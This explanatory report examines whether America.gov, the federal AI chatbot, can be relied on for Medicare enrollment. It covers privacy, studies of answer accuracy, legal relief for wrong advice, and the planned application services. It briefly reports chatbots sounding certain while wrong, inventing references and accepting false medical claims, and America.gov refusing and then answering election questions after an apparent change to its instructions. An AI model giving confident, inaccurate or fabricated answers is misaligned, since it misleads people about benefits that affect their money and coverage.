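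None of these statements covers how long GSA keeps the questions, because the two-hour limit concerns answers and the other promise concerns outside companies. ODI, the California state office behind a similar assistant, keeps a record of each chat for 60 days to improve the answers, then deletes or anonymizes it, according to its *Privacy policy*. America.gov lets users rate its replies, and ratings are of little use to a developer who can't see the question and answer. GSA may therefore keep some record, perhaps with personal details removed.

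General federal rules don't settle the matter either. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, covered August 2026 guidance on when agencies have to preserve AI material. The guidance contains no single rule for every case, so using a government chatbot doesn't by itself determine whether GSA has to keep the conversation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found gaps on privacy in the White House budget office's AI guidance for agencies. For now, users depend mostly on the promises in the site's own notice.

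### Uploading a Medicare or Social Security letter

Uploading a letter is probably the most useful function for people who are new to Medicare, because official letters are hard to read and often have deadlines. It also exposes the most information, because a letter may contain the person's full name, address, benefit amount and an identifying number, while a typed question contains only what they chose to write. A Medicare summary of recent claims also lists the doctors the person saw and the services they received.

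In a letter about AI.gov, a separate government AI project, Senator Schatz's office warned that people can suffer identity theft or even lose federal benefits if their Social Security, passport or Medicare numbers leak. America.gov is not known to have leaked anyone's number. But a person who asks the site to explain a letter gains nothing by including their number, since the site can explain the letter just as well without it.

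The safest method is to type out the confusing paragraph and the notice's name and date. Someone who wants to upload the whole letter can cover the name, address and numbers on the paper before scanning it. Drawing a black box over text in an existing PDF is riskier, because some programs leave the words in the file under the box, where a computer can still read them. Saving a screenshot of the covered page as a new PDF avoids this.

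People should leave in the dates, the dollar amounts and the reason SSA or Medicare gives for its decision. The amounts are private too, but a letter about a higher Part B premium is hard to understand without them. The date of the letter matters most, because the appeal deadline usually depends on it.

Asking America.gov about a letter also does not count as replying to it. The site files nothing, so the deadlines in the letter still apply. For example, someone who wants to turn down automatic Part B might upload the letter that came with their Medicare card, read how to refuse, and close the page thinking they had dealt with it. They would still have Part B and have to pay for it.

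America.gov also can't check whether SSA sent a letter. A fake notice that asks for a payment or a Medicare number can look convincing, and a model's explanation of the notice may make it seem more official. The site might point out warning signs, but to confirm that the letter is real, the person has to contact SSA using a phone number from the agency's website, not the one printed on the letter.

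### Changes since the launch

The best-documented changes so far are in which political questions the site refused to answer during its first two days. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the site avoided certain political questions but still contradicted other claims by Trump. The White House told Lotz that it would continue to update the site to give people accurate information. It can presumably change both the site and its privacy notice without announcing each change, so it is safest to read the current notice before uploading a letter.

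Some changes will come from the agencies whose pages America.gov uses. At a conference on 13 November, Zack Schwartz, a senior technology official at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), said the department had been working with America.gov. Will (2026), in *VA website gets a redesign with more AI-friendly updates coming*, reported that Schwartz's team was studying how language models navigate VA's website and planned related updates for 2027. Dille (2026), in *VA plans further VA.gov updates as it looks to expand AI integration*, also described the aim as shaping how AI tools interact with VA's website.

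This work could improve some Medicare answers without changing America.gov. A system that finds only half of the rule on VA health care and late-enrollment penalties could give a veteran advice that costs them money. Clearer VA pages would help with such questions. For most people turning 65, though, the answer depends on what SSA and CMS have written.

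## How reliable are its answers, and who pays for a wrong one?

Nobody seems to have published a test of America.gov on Medicare questions, so its error rate on them is unknown. Anyone who acts on a wrong answer bears the consequences at first. Federal law lets the government undo some enrollment mistakes that its own people caused. A mistake caused by an answer from America.gov may well qualify, but no agency or court appears to have ruled on this.

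### The CBS News test

Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the site 37 health questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects the day after it launched. She reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some right and some wrong.

On launch day, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a conference that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Gounder points out that America.gov's health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

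In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism and added false information, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). The old page had said that studies show no link. A chatbot that uses only official sources could summarize the new page accurately and still misinform the reader, and better software would not fix that kind of error.

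Medicare's enrollment rules are less exposed to this problem. CMS also belongs to Kennedy's department, but it runs the program its pages describe, and those pages are mostly right about deadlines and premiums. The bigger danger is that the site applies a correct rule to the wrong person. Unlike the question of whether vaccines cause autism, whether someone can put off Part B depends on their job and insurance. The CBS test therefore shows very little about Medicare, because a chatbot could repeat the CDC's claim and still get every Part B deadline right, or do well on vaccines and badly mislead someone who works for a small firm.

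The test was also small. Even a perfect score on 37 Medicare questions would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. KFF published one user's check of several chatbots and warned that her experience could not be generalized, because answers can change with the user, the question and updates to the model. The same caution applies to a test of America.gov on its second day.

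### Tests of other chatbots

Two larger studies measured how chatbots handle medical questions. Neither tested America.gov or Medicare rules, but both found weaknesses that could matter for Medicare.

For a study in BMJ Open, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots included Gemini and Grok, the two models behind America.gov. Half of the 250 answers were inaccurate or incomplete, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, an article from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service.

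The five chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and their overall quality did not differ significantly. Gemini gave the fewest highly problematic answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that Grok gave more than expected, 29 out of 50. That figure is surprisingly high given that the study found no significant difference overall, and it may also include Grok's milder errors. If the gap between Gemini and Grok is real, it matters which of them answers Medicare questions on America.gov.

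These results are nearly two years old, and companies have replaced many of the models since. The researchers also chose subjects on which misinformation is common, so the results don't suggest that half of America.gov's Medicare answers will be wrong. The study's finding about tone may have held up better. The chatbots nearly always sounded certain, gave few caveats, and refused only two of the 250 questions. Someone reading a confident answer about Part B would have trouble telling whether the model had missed an exception.

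The chatbots also made up some references, and their references were on average only 40% complete. America.gov should give better references because it links to existing government pages, though an answer with a real link can still be wrong.

The other study, published in the Lancet in January 2026, tested whether chatbots accept false medical claims. The most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of made-up claims as true, and the worst accepted more than half (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The paper noted that many of these models had also changed since the tests.

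Medicare questions often contain a false assumption. For example, someone might ask, "I have employer coverage through COBRA until December 2027, so when should I sign up for Part B?" A good answer would begin by correcting the assumption, because Medicare does not count COBRA as coverage from a current job. A chatbot that misses the error could use the wrong rule to calculate a date and link to an accurate page about coverage for current workers.

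### How accurate is human help?

People give wrong Medicare advice too. In 2004, GAO investigators called 1-800-MEDICARE 420 times, asking each of six questions 70 times, for the report *Accuracy of Responses from the 1-800-MEDICARE Help Line Should Be Improved*. Staff answered accurately in 61% of the calls and inaccurately in 29%. The other 10% produced no answer, mostly because of failed transfers and dropped calls. When staff did answer the question, they were accurate about 68% of the time.

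GAO traced many of the errors to staff who did not find the right script or did not use it properly. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it picks the wrong passage from official pages. The GAO figures are 22 years old, so they can't show how good the phone line is now. They also can't show how it compares with America.gov, because nobody has put the same questions to both.

Counselors at the State Health Insurance Assistance Programs can keep asking questions until they know enough about a person's situation, and they have no financial interest in the choice. An accuracy score may not reflect these advantages. Brokers can ask the same questions, but insurers pay them commission when people join private plans. A broker earns nothing by telling a 65-year-old to stay on an employer's plan for two more years. The broker's advice may still be right, but the commission is a reason to get a second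 opinion.

GAO's method would suit America.gov well. The site may give different answers to the same question, so testers could ask each question dozens of times. They could also change one fact at a time, such as whether the employer has 18 or 22 staff. They could then see how often the site gets the rule right, and whether it asks for a needed fact that the question leaves out.

### How a correct page can lead to wrong advice

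Suppose the worker who turns 65 in February 2027 asks America.gov, "I have insurance through my job. Can I wait?" The site finds an official page explaining that people with coverage from a current job can delay Part B without a penalty. That is true, but it would be bad advice if the employer had only 18 staff, because Medicare would normally pay first. On a $10,000 outpatient bill, Medicare's share would be roughly $8,000 once the worker had met the deductible, and the employer's plan might refuse to pay it.

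The size rule has exceptions. For people under 65 who have Medicare because of a disability, the threshold is 100 employees instead of 20. A 60-year-old on disability benefits whose husband works for a firm with 60 staff should expect Medicare to pay first, but a chatbot that found only the rule for older workers would give the opposite answer. A 12-person firm may also count as large if it shares a health plan with bigger employers.

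Dates cause similar trouble. About one person in 30 is born on the first of a month and so has an earlier initial enrollment period. Someone who turns 65 on 1 March 2027 has to sign up by the end of May, but if the site overlooked the exception, it would give them until the end of June. A person who waited until June would then have to sign up in the general enrollment period in January 2028, and their coverage would start in February, seven months later than expected.

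Some advice also depends on the state. New York lets people buy a Medigap policy at any time of year, whatever their health, so the six-month window matters much less there. An answer that suits someone in New York could lead someone in Ohio to put off buying a policy that they may not be able to get later.

Erring on the side of caution usually costs less, but someone at a large employer who joins Part B a year too early still pays $2,512.80 in premiums, at the 2027 rate, for coverage they may hardly use.

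People often discover these errors months later, when a claim is denied or a penalty appears on a bill. America.gov lets users rate an answer, but ratings will probably catch confusing answers much better than wrong ones, because someone who has just read a clear but wrong explanation has no reason to rate it badly.

### Answers that change

Within about a day of its launch, America.gov answered questions about the 2020 election, refused some of them and then answered them again. When it refused Lotz's question, it listed "election results" among the things it would not provide, which suggests that someone had written an instruction about them. But the wording of the question may explain some of the variation, because one of her colleagues got different responses depending on whether he asked who won or what federal sources said about who won.

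In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) wrote that the chatbot "was censored" within hours of its launch. That is plausible, but neither the White House nor GSA has confirmed it. The White House's statement about the site did not explain the refusals. The Straits Times reported that the change had led to speculation that the administration had interfered.

The people who run the site would have little political reason to change an answer about Part B deadlines, and most edits would probably be corrections. But if a correction isn't announced, someone who relied on the earlier answer may ask the same question a year later, get the right answer, and have nothing to show that the site once gave them a wrong one.

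### Relief for the government's mistakes

Section 1837(h) of the Social Security Act allows the government to correct some enrollment mistakes, a remedy officials call equitable relief. It covers Part B, and Part A for people who have to buy it. The person's enrollment, or failure to enroll, must have been "unintentional, inadvertent, or erroneous" and must have resulted from the "error, misrepresentation, or inaction" of a federal officer, employee or agent.

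If SSA or CMS accepts the claim, the agency can open a special enrollment period, backdate coverage, adjust the premium or combine these remedies. The 67-year-old who left a job in June 2026, went onto COBRA and missed the February 2027 deadline for Part B could qualify for relief if a federal employee had told them that COBRA counted as coverage from a job. If they discovered the mistake in September 2027, SSA could let them join immediately, without waiting for January or paying the 10% penalty.

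If this person asked for Part B backdated to March 2027, they would owe $1,465.80 in premiums for the seven months from March to September. Paying that would be worthwhile for someone with a large hospital bill, but a healthy person might prefer coverage that starts now.

Under the law, the government "may" grant relief but does not have to, and this discretion makes a refusal hard to challenge. CMS has sometimes used this power for whole groups. Until June 2020, it let certain people join Part B without a penalty if they had kept Affordable Care Act marketplace plans after becoming eligible for Medicare, because many had not received the information they needed to decide. If America.gov gave thousands of people the same wrong answer, CMS could offer similar group relief so that they would not each have to make a separate case.

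### Would an America.gov answer count?

No published decision or SSA instruction appears to settle whether a wrong answer from America.gov can support a claim under section 1837(h). The following is inference from the wording of the law.

The wording favors the user in covering errors by any federal officer, employee or agent, not just those working for SSA or CMS. GSA, which operates America.gov, is a federal agency, so its lack of authority over Medicare should not matter.

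It is harder to say who made the error when a chatbot's answer is wrong. The model isn't an officer or employee, and the law normally uses "agent" for a person or company that acts on another's behalf. A user would have a stronger argument that federal employees made the error when they chose the model, wrote its instructions and published its answers as the government's own. The user could also point to the suppliers, because the Medicare regulation on equitable relief covers anyone "authorized by the Federal Government to act in its behalf", which might include a company that generates answers for a federal website. But SSA could reasonably doubt that supplying a tool makes Google and xAI the government's representatives.

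There is some precedent for granting relief for a website's mistake. For 2026 coverage, CMS gave people extra time to switch if they had chosen a Medicare Advantage plan because Medicare.gov wrongly listed their doctor in the plan's network. This applied to private plans and a site that CMS runs, so it does not bind SSA in a Part B case, but it shows that the government can accept responsibility for wrong information without identifying an employee who spoke to the person.

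A 2024 Canadian case dealt more directly with who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake. Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it awarded Moffatt damages. The decision does not bind US courts, and it involved a private company, but the same reasoning would make it hard for GSA to blame the software for a wrong answer.

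SSA might accept that the government is responsible and still deny the claim. If the user didn't mention that their insurance was COBRA, the agency could decide that the site's answer was correct for the facts it was given. It could also argue that the linked page contained the right rule. A claim would be strongest if the user had given all the relevant facts and the answer plainly contradicted Medicare's rules.

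Disclaimers make this harder to predict. America.gov warns some users that it cannot give investment, tax or legal advice. Section 1837(h) makes no exception for disclaimers, but SSA could consider one when deciding whether the answer caused the mistake. The user could reply that the government had encouraged people to rely on the site. Legum reported that Trump said at the launch, "Simply ask for what you need and America.gov will provide answers." A general warning about legal advice would look weak against that statement, especially for a routine question about when to sign up.

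### Proving what the site told someone

A person asks for equitable relief by writing to their local Social Security office. Advocates for people with Medicare suggest including the date of the advice, who gave it, what it was, what the person did as a result, and the remedy they want. The agency looks for evidence that the mistake happened, such as a letter, a note in its records or a statement from the employee involved.

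SSA has a stricter written rule for misinformation about its cash benefits. If someone delayed a claim because an SSA employee misinformed them, the agency can treat the claim as if it had arrived earlier, but only if something besides the person's word supports their account. The rule covers only misinformation from SSA's own employees. An error on America.gov about when to claim a retirement benefit could therefore be harder to fix than a similar error about Part B.

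A chatbot user can have better evidence than a phone caller, because the exact words appear on the screen. But without an account, the user may not be able to retrieve the conversation later. Before acting on an important answer, a person should save the whole page as a PDF or take screenshots showing their question, the answer, the links and the date. A screenshot of the answer alone leaves out the facts they gave the site, and the outcome of their case may depend on those facts.

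It also makes sense to call SSA to confirm the answer and to write down the employee's name. The call may catch the mistake before it does any harm. If the employee repeats the mistake, the person has a much more familiar claim, because section 1837(h) plainly covers an error by an SSA employee.

### Why bad advice doesn't create a right to payment

The Supreme Court held in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) that the government does not have to pay a benefit just because an official told someone they qualified for it.

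Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, received a federal disability pension because of poor eyesight. He would lose it if he earned too much from other work. Before taking on extra hours as a school bus driver, he asked a Navy personnel office about the limit. The staff gave him the old rule, which Congress had already changed, and an out-of-date form that repeated it. He followed their advice, went over the new limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

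The Court accepted that Richmond had received wrong information but ruled against him because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law. If a mistaken employee could create a right to payment, employees could in effect change the law by describing it wrongly. The majority also worried that agencies would give the public less information if every error could cost them money. The same worry would apply to a chatbot that answers questions from millions of people.

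An earlier case is even closer to the situation of an America.gov user. In 1974 Ann Hansen asked an SSA representative about a benefit for mothers, and he wrongly told her she did not qualify. His manual instructed him to suggest that she file a written application, but he did not. She applied about a year later, after learning of the mistake, and sued for the extra benefits she would have received if she had applied when she first asked. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to award them.

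These cases do not block relief under section 1837(h), because Congress authorized any backdated coverage or lower premium granted under it. Richmond's claim had no such authorization. But someone whose case falls outside the section can't win payment in court simply because the government's website was wrong.

Suing for damages would probably fail too. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence but excludes claims arising from misrepresentation, and courts have applied that exclusion to careless mistakes as well as deliberate lies. Moffatt, by contrast, won his case because the airline had negligently misinformed him.

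### Losses that equitable relief may not reach

Section 1837(h) deals with enrollment, but wrong advice can also cause losses involving private insurers or the tax authorities. The remedies in this table depend on SSA or CMS accepting an America.gov error as the government's own, and neither agency is known to have done so.

| Loss after a wrong answer | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Part B penalty | SSA or CMS can remove it under section 1837(h) |
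| Medical bills from months without Part B | Backdated coverage, if the person pays the missed premiums |
| Missed chance to join a Part D plan | A separate special enrollment period for federal errors |
| Part D penalty | A review of the penalty, which the person has to request |
| Missed Medigap window | No direct remedy under section 1837(h); state law may help |
| Tax penalty on a Health Savings Account | Withdrawing the excess money, with its earnings, before the tax deadline |

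The Medigap loss could be the most serious in the long run. SSA can restore someone's place in Part B, but section 1837(h) gives it no power to make a private insurer sell them a Medigap policy. A person who becomes ill after the six-month Medigap window closes may have to stay in Original Medicare without Medigap, or join a Medicare Advantage plan they would not otherwise have chosen. Anyone using America.gov to decide about Medigap should check the answer with a counselor in their own state before the window closes.

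## What is the Medicare application planned for 2027 meant to do?

The second phase is meant to let people apply for Medicare on America.gov itself, using records the government already has. So far the public has seen only a demonstration video, on the site's "coming soon" page. Passports are further along, with a State Department trial of first-time applications through America.gov scheduled for November 2026. The trial's rules give some idea of what a real Medicare application might involve.

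### The demonstration, step by step

The fullest account of the video is Kniep's, from the day after the launch. In it, the user gives America.gov permission to fetch their records from Social Security, the VA and Medicare, including job history, military service and benefits. They review the records, answer a few yes-or-no questions and submit the application. They can then follow its progress on the site.

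The user would also have to sign in, which the site doesn't require today. In FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026), Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's chief information officer, described people signing in through Login.gov before they reach Medicare or Social Security services.

The table compares the steps in the video with what applicants do now. The savings are inferences, because the government has not published any estimate of the time or paperwork involved.

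| Step in the video | What people do now | Work it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Give permission to fetch records | Find their own papers and numbers | Searching for papers that a federal agency already has |
| The site gathers the records | Enter the details in SSA's online application, or give them by phone or at an office | Much of the typing |
| Review the records | Check their own entries | None, since people would check the government's entries instead |
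| Answer a few yes-or-no questions | Work out which application or form they need and answer its questions | Possibly the choice of form |
| Submit the application | Submit it to SSA | Moving to another site |
| Track the application | Check with SSA online or by phone | Going back to another site |

The application would save this work only for people who have to apply, since SSA enrolls the others automatically. An earlier government project tried to help the same group. *Streamlining Medicare-only Enrollment* (2023), from the White House budget office (OMB), describes people who are 65 and eligible for Medicare but not yet receiving a Social Security pension. They worked out whether they qualified mainly from CMS information, then went to SSA's site to enroll. So far, America.gov has added a third site to that process. The second phase would let people check whether they qualify and enroll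 in one place.

SSA already takes Medicare applications online, so the video doesn't show the first online application. Medicare Rights Center's *Social Security Administration Expands Online Medicare Enrollment Process on SSA.gov* explains that the online application used to be open only to people joining Parts A and B together. People who already had Part A and wanted to add Part B in a special enrollment period had to bring their documents to SSA or, once the pandemic began, fax them. The agencies then let more of these people apply online.

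### How much paperwork would disappear?

Fetching records from the three agencies may save less work than the video suggests. SSA already has most people's earnings, because employers report wages to it. SSA rarely needs military discharge papers from new applicants, so the VA's records would mostly save applicants from typing in their dates of service. People joining Medicare for the first time have little or no Medicare record to fetch, although the record would help someone who has Part A and wants to add Part B.

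The papers that cause the most trouble often come from other organizations. Employers confirm the dates of job coverage, the immigration service issues status documents, and states keep birth records and run Medicaid. Kniep doesn't mention any of them. Unless the finished version connects to these sources, it will save the most effort for people with the simplest applications, and people with complicated ones will still have to collect papers.

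### Parts A and B, or a private plan too?

The video probably covers only Parts A and B. Job history and military service belong in an application to SSA, but they don't help anyone choose a Medicare Advantage or Part D plan. To help with that choice, the site would need to ask which drugs a person takes and which doctors they want to keep, then compare the costs of the plans available where they live, which a few yes-or-no questions could hardly do.

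The White House has hinted at something broader. Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, gave one of the live demonstrations at the launch, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026). A short White House video says of a woman named Lisa Desmond, "She can enroll, find doctors, get medicines," according to the text in Semblen's *Hello, America* (2026). This is probably about Medicare, since the next line is about the health department. Finding doctors and getting medicines could involve choosing a plan, but the line could also describe a page of links to Medicare's existing search tools.

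If the application covers only Parts A and B, someone could submit it, see on the tracker that SSA has approved it, and still have no drug coverage and risk a Part D penalty. The site could prevent this by telling people when they submit that they haven't yet chosen a drug plan.

### Would it warn people about penalties?

Kniep does not mention a warning about penalties. One would be fairly easy to add, because the site could work out the Part B deadline from a person's date of birth and the dates of their job coverage, then show what waiting would cost.

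But only people who open the application would see a warning inside it. Those who don't know they have to apply would need a letter or message before they turned 65, and the preview doesn't appear to include one.

The government tried to improve notices for people new to Medicare in 2015, when the Obama administration announced that SSA and the health department would work on them together. The Medicare Rights Center (2015), which advocates for people in the program, welcomed the plan because "honest mistakes" could lead to lifetime penalties and gaps in coverage. Four years later, MedPAC found that some people were still getting no notice.

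The project behind the 2023 OMB study also considered problems other than paperwork. *Approaching Retirement*, a Biden administration page about the project, lists possible research into contacting people directly and using the health department's powers to prevent unintentional lifelong penalties. The America.gov preview seems to address a narrower problem, the effort of applying.

An easier application could lead some people to join Part B too early. A worker who turns 65 in February 2027 and is already covered by a large employer's plan might sign up because it takes only a few minutes. They would then pay premiums for coverage they hardly use and start their Medigap enrollment window too soon. Asking applicants whether their insurance comes from a current job and whether that employer has at least 20 employees would catch most such cases. It is unclear whether the planned application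 includes these questions.

### Who would decide, and how quickly?

SSA would almost certainly still decide who gets Parts A and B. Bati said that the White House, the studio and GSA "don't own" the functions people will reach through America.gov. She gave the example of passports, describing the site as a doorway to the State Department's systems. The same arrangement would make sense for Medicare, since the studio and GSA have no authority over it.

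America.gov could still affect SSA's decision. If it fetches the wrong record or asks a confusing question, SSA may apply its rules correctly to the wrong information. The studio has not said whether Gemini, Grok or ordinary software would choose the questions and fill in the form. Ordinary software would be easier to test because it should handle identical applications the same way.

A quicker application also doesn't guarantee a quicker decision. If SSA's staff process claims as they do now, the tracker will mostly show people that they are still waiting. Former government technology officials have raised a similar problem. In *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*, Robles (2026) reported their proposal to change the systems that determine eligibility and enroll people, as well as the website. A related idea in the Biden-era project was for software to process Medicare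 claims automatically by default.

### What if the records are wrong or missing?

The review step gives people a chance to notice mistakes, though they may check details less carefully when the government has filled them in. It isn't clear whether they could correct mistakes on America.gov. If SSA's record shows 39 quarters of work instead of 40, a person could have to pay a Part A premium of $328 a month in 2027, or $3,936 a year.

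A missing record could delay coverage if the application counts from the day the file is complete rather than the day it was submitted. Suppose the worker applies on 30 January 2027 for coverage from 1 February, and one record doesn't arrive until 3 February. If the completion date counts, their coverage could start a month late. The tracker would be most useful here if it told people exactly what was missing and whether their coverage would still start on time.

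### First-time passports

The passport demonstration looks even simpler than the Medicare one. The user confirms their details, adds a photo, chooses a passport book, a card or both, and pays online. Kniep notes a sample fee of $165 and an estimated wait of two to four weeks. *Americans Will Soon Apply for Passports on iPhone. Could Canada Follow?* (Quintet, 2026) describes a demonstration of the whole process on a phone.

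The State Department has since set out a real version, a pilot due to run from 16 November 2026 to 20 November 2027. Dille (2026), in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*, reported that people would reach it through America.gov. The process has many more steps than the demonstration, as Sanchez (2026), in *New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday*, explains:

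1. Applicants answer questions on America.gov to check that they qualify.
2. They go to Login.gov to prove their identity.
3. They return to America.gov, review their details, add others such as their occupation and an emergency contact, and upload a photo.
4. They record a video of themselves declaring, under penalty of perjury, that the information is true.
5. A passport agent reviews the recording and the other material before the department issues the passport.

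A finished Medicare application could easily gain extra steps in the same way. The pilot doesn't let anyone sign or submit an application for someone else. A rule like this would matter a great deal to older people because, for example, a daughter could not apply for Medicare on her father's behalf.

The pilot starts with adults living in the United States who are either applying for their first passport with a naturalization certificate or have had a passport before but can't use the ordinary renewal form, for instance because they got their last one as a child. A federal agency should already have a record of both groups' citizenship. People who rely on a state birth certificate have to wait for a later phase. The difficulty of checking state records may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because the department also postponed some groups with federal documents, such as citizens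 whose births abroad a US consulate recorded.

Both reports on the pilot came out before 16 November, so they aren't evidence that it opened. If it did, America.gov already takes passport applications. The description of the first phase as a site that files no applications would then be out of date for passports, though it is still accurate for Medicare.

### Do first-time applications or renewals come first?

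First-time applications are due to reach America.gov before renewals, which went online earlier on a different website. Reports that seem to disagree about the order are mostly describing different sites.

The State Department was already renewing some passports through its own online system in 2025. Federal News Network's *Passport demand is ‘magnitudes’ higher, but State Dept isn’t seeing backlogs* (2025) reports that the system was open to adults whose passports had expired within the past five years or would expire within a year. In August 2026 the department proposed dropping the one-year limit and letting qualified applicants abroad use the system. Quintet's report that renewals will follow first-time applications in early 2027 refers to their move to America.gov, not to the department's existing system.

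Officials have also given different dates for first-time applications. At the launch, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they would begin "next year", and IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* (2026) notes that the administration gave no precise date. Kniep took Rubio to mean possibly as soon as this winter. Bati later said the process would start in December 2026. The pilot's November date is earlier than any of these, perhaps because the officials meant a wider opening.

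Kniep writes that the State Department wants most Americans to be applying through America.gov by the end of 2027, while Bati promised only that the "vast majority" would be able to apply online. Even Bati's version looks optimistic, because the pilot excludes children and runs almost to the end of 2027, and its stated purpose is to inform a "potential" move to permanent online applications.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Passport Services* describes a law that requires the State Department to extend online applications to most applicants, including adults seeking a first passport, while keeping human officers to authorize passports. No similar law appears to require the Medicare application.

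### Federal jobs and marriage certificates

The third preview video is about finding a federal job. A user uploads a résumé, and the site suggests matching openings, showing pay, location and remote days side by side. This may be one of the easier services to build, because the government already publishes its vacancies on USAJOBS. Kniep describes the matching but doesn't mention submitting applications, so users may still have to apply elsewhere.

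The plan for marriage certificates would need much more cooperation. Kniep says a newly married person will upload the certificate once, and it will reach every agency that needs it. Gebbia used the same example at the launch, but FedScoop reports a smaller promise from him, that the person will be able to submit their documents without leaving the site.

An uploaded marriage certificate is a copy, and not all agencies accept copies. SSA, for example, requires originals or certified copies of birth records. The agencies would have to accept the upload or confirm the marriage with the office that recorded it. A federal website also wouldn't necessarily update driver's licenses, because states issue them.

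### Promised dates and current status

White House publicity doesn't clearly distinguish planned services from working ones. In its "Hello, America" video, dated 31 October, the White House described America.gov as "one place to get everything done across the entire government", although Medicare applications were still months away. The table shows what was working and what was planned as of 6 December 2026.

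| Service | Promised date | Who promised it | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and links on America.gov | 29 September 2026 | White House | Working |
| Medicare application | Early 2027 | America.gov's "coming soon" page, as an example of the second phase | Demonstration only |
| First-time passports for limited groups | 16 November 2026 | State Department | Start date has passed; opening unconfirmed |
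| First-time passports more widely | December 2026, this winter or 2027, depending on the statement | Bati and Rubio | Promise; no confirmed wider opening |
| Online passport applications for most Americans | End of 2027 | State Department and Bati | Promise |
| Passport renewals on the State Department's own system | Already available in 2025 | State Department | Working for eligible adults |
| Passport renewals on America.gov | Early 2027 | "Coming soon" page for renewals in general; Quintet reports it for passports | Promise |
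| Federal job matching | Early 2027 | "Coming soon" page | Demonstration only |
| One marriage certificate for all agencies | 2027 | Gebbia for submitting documents on the site; Kniep reports the wider plan | Promise |

The worker who turns 65 in mid-February 2027 shouldn't wait for the new Medicare application, which is planned for "early 2027." That could easily mean March, which would be too late for coverage starting February 1. They can apply through SSA now.

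## How is America.gov to connect to agency systems?

At launch, America.gov used only public web pages and had no connection to the systems that process Medicare applications. To take an application, it would have to identify the applicant, get some of their records, send the application to SSA and receive SSA's decision.

Much of what the connection requires already exists, including a shared sign-in and a regular flow of enrollment data from SSA to CMS. The harder job is connecting these to a third agency's website without breaking the privacy laws that govern each agency's records.

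### What the order requires

The America.gov order covers federal services with more than 100,000 users a year, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a blog post that cites the order section by section. Medicare enrollment passes that threshold, but some less common ways to enroll might not. If agencies count each form separately, America.gov could accept the ordinary application but still send people with exceptional circumstances to a local office.

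Reports differ on how broad the exemptions are. Kniep writes that taxes and anything tied to national security are exempt. Bureaucracy Times gives a narrower list: tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The narrower list is probably closer to the order's wording because it names specific bodies. Neither version exempts SSA, CMS or the VA. The exemptions could still affect military retirees, because the Department of War runs TRICARE for Life, their health coverage after 65, which generally requires Part B. They might one day enroll in Part B on America.gov and still have to deal with TRICARE separately.

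Reports also disagree about who must act within 90 days of the order, by 28 December 2026. According to the headline of 鲍's report, agencies have 90 days to connect. Kniep writes that OMB, the White House budget office, has 90 days to tell agencies how to connect, and Bureaucracy Times also refers to a 90-day implementation memo from OMB. The deadline is much more likely to be OMB's. Two accounts support that reading, one of them based on the order's individual sections, and agencies could hardly finish connecting on the day their instructions are due.

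SSA and CMS therefore probably don't need a working link by 28 December. OMB's memo may set dates for them, and it should be a better guide than the 90-day deadline to when Medicare applications will open.

### Anonymous questions and identified applications

At the launch, Gebbia said that people don't have to log in to America.gov and that the site doesn't track them. According to its privacy page, the site also doesn't save conversations. But Bureaucracy Times points out that the order's opening section describes a site "through which an individual may sign in", and that section 4(b) directs GSA to use Login.gov for this.

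These statements can both be true if people can ask questions anonymously and sign in only to apply. Oz presented a similar plan at the launch, in which people would verify their identity through Login.gov and pass that information to CMS, SSA and the VA.

It is less clear how the site would handle a question asked halfway through an application. Someone who has signed in to apply for Part B might ask what happens if they leave their job because of cancer. The site could keep that question separate from the application or attach it to their name. The promises made at launch were about a site without accounts, so they don't settle which it would do.

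### What Login.gov checks

Login.gov has more than 100 million accounts and over 500 million sign-ins a year, according to the *Login.gov Program Roadmap* (2025). It does two separate jobs. Authentication confirms that the person signing in is the one who set up the account, usually with a password and a second check such as a code sent to a phone. Identity verification confirms that the person is who they claim to be. A basic account requires little more than an email address, which isn't enough to prove that an earnings history belongs to the person asking to see it.

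To verify their identity, people generally need a government ID, their Social Security number, and a phone number or mailing address that Login.gov can check. Some can finish in person at a post office. Anyone whose coverage depends on applying by the end of a month should allow time for this, especially if they must wait for a mailed code.

The Office of Management and Budget set the current rules in a memo of 31 August 2026, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*. Agencies must offer Login.gov on public websites where individuals sign in. If a service also needs identity verification, the agency must use Login.gov for that too, unless it decides that Login.gov doesn't meet the service's particular needs. The memo mostly enforces a basic duty that a 2015 law had already given agencies.

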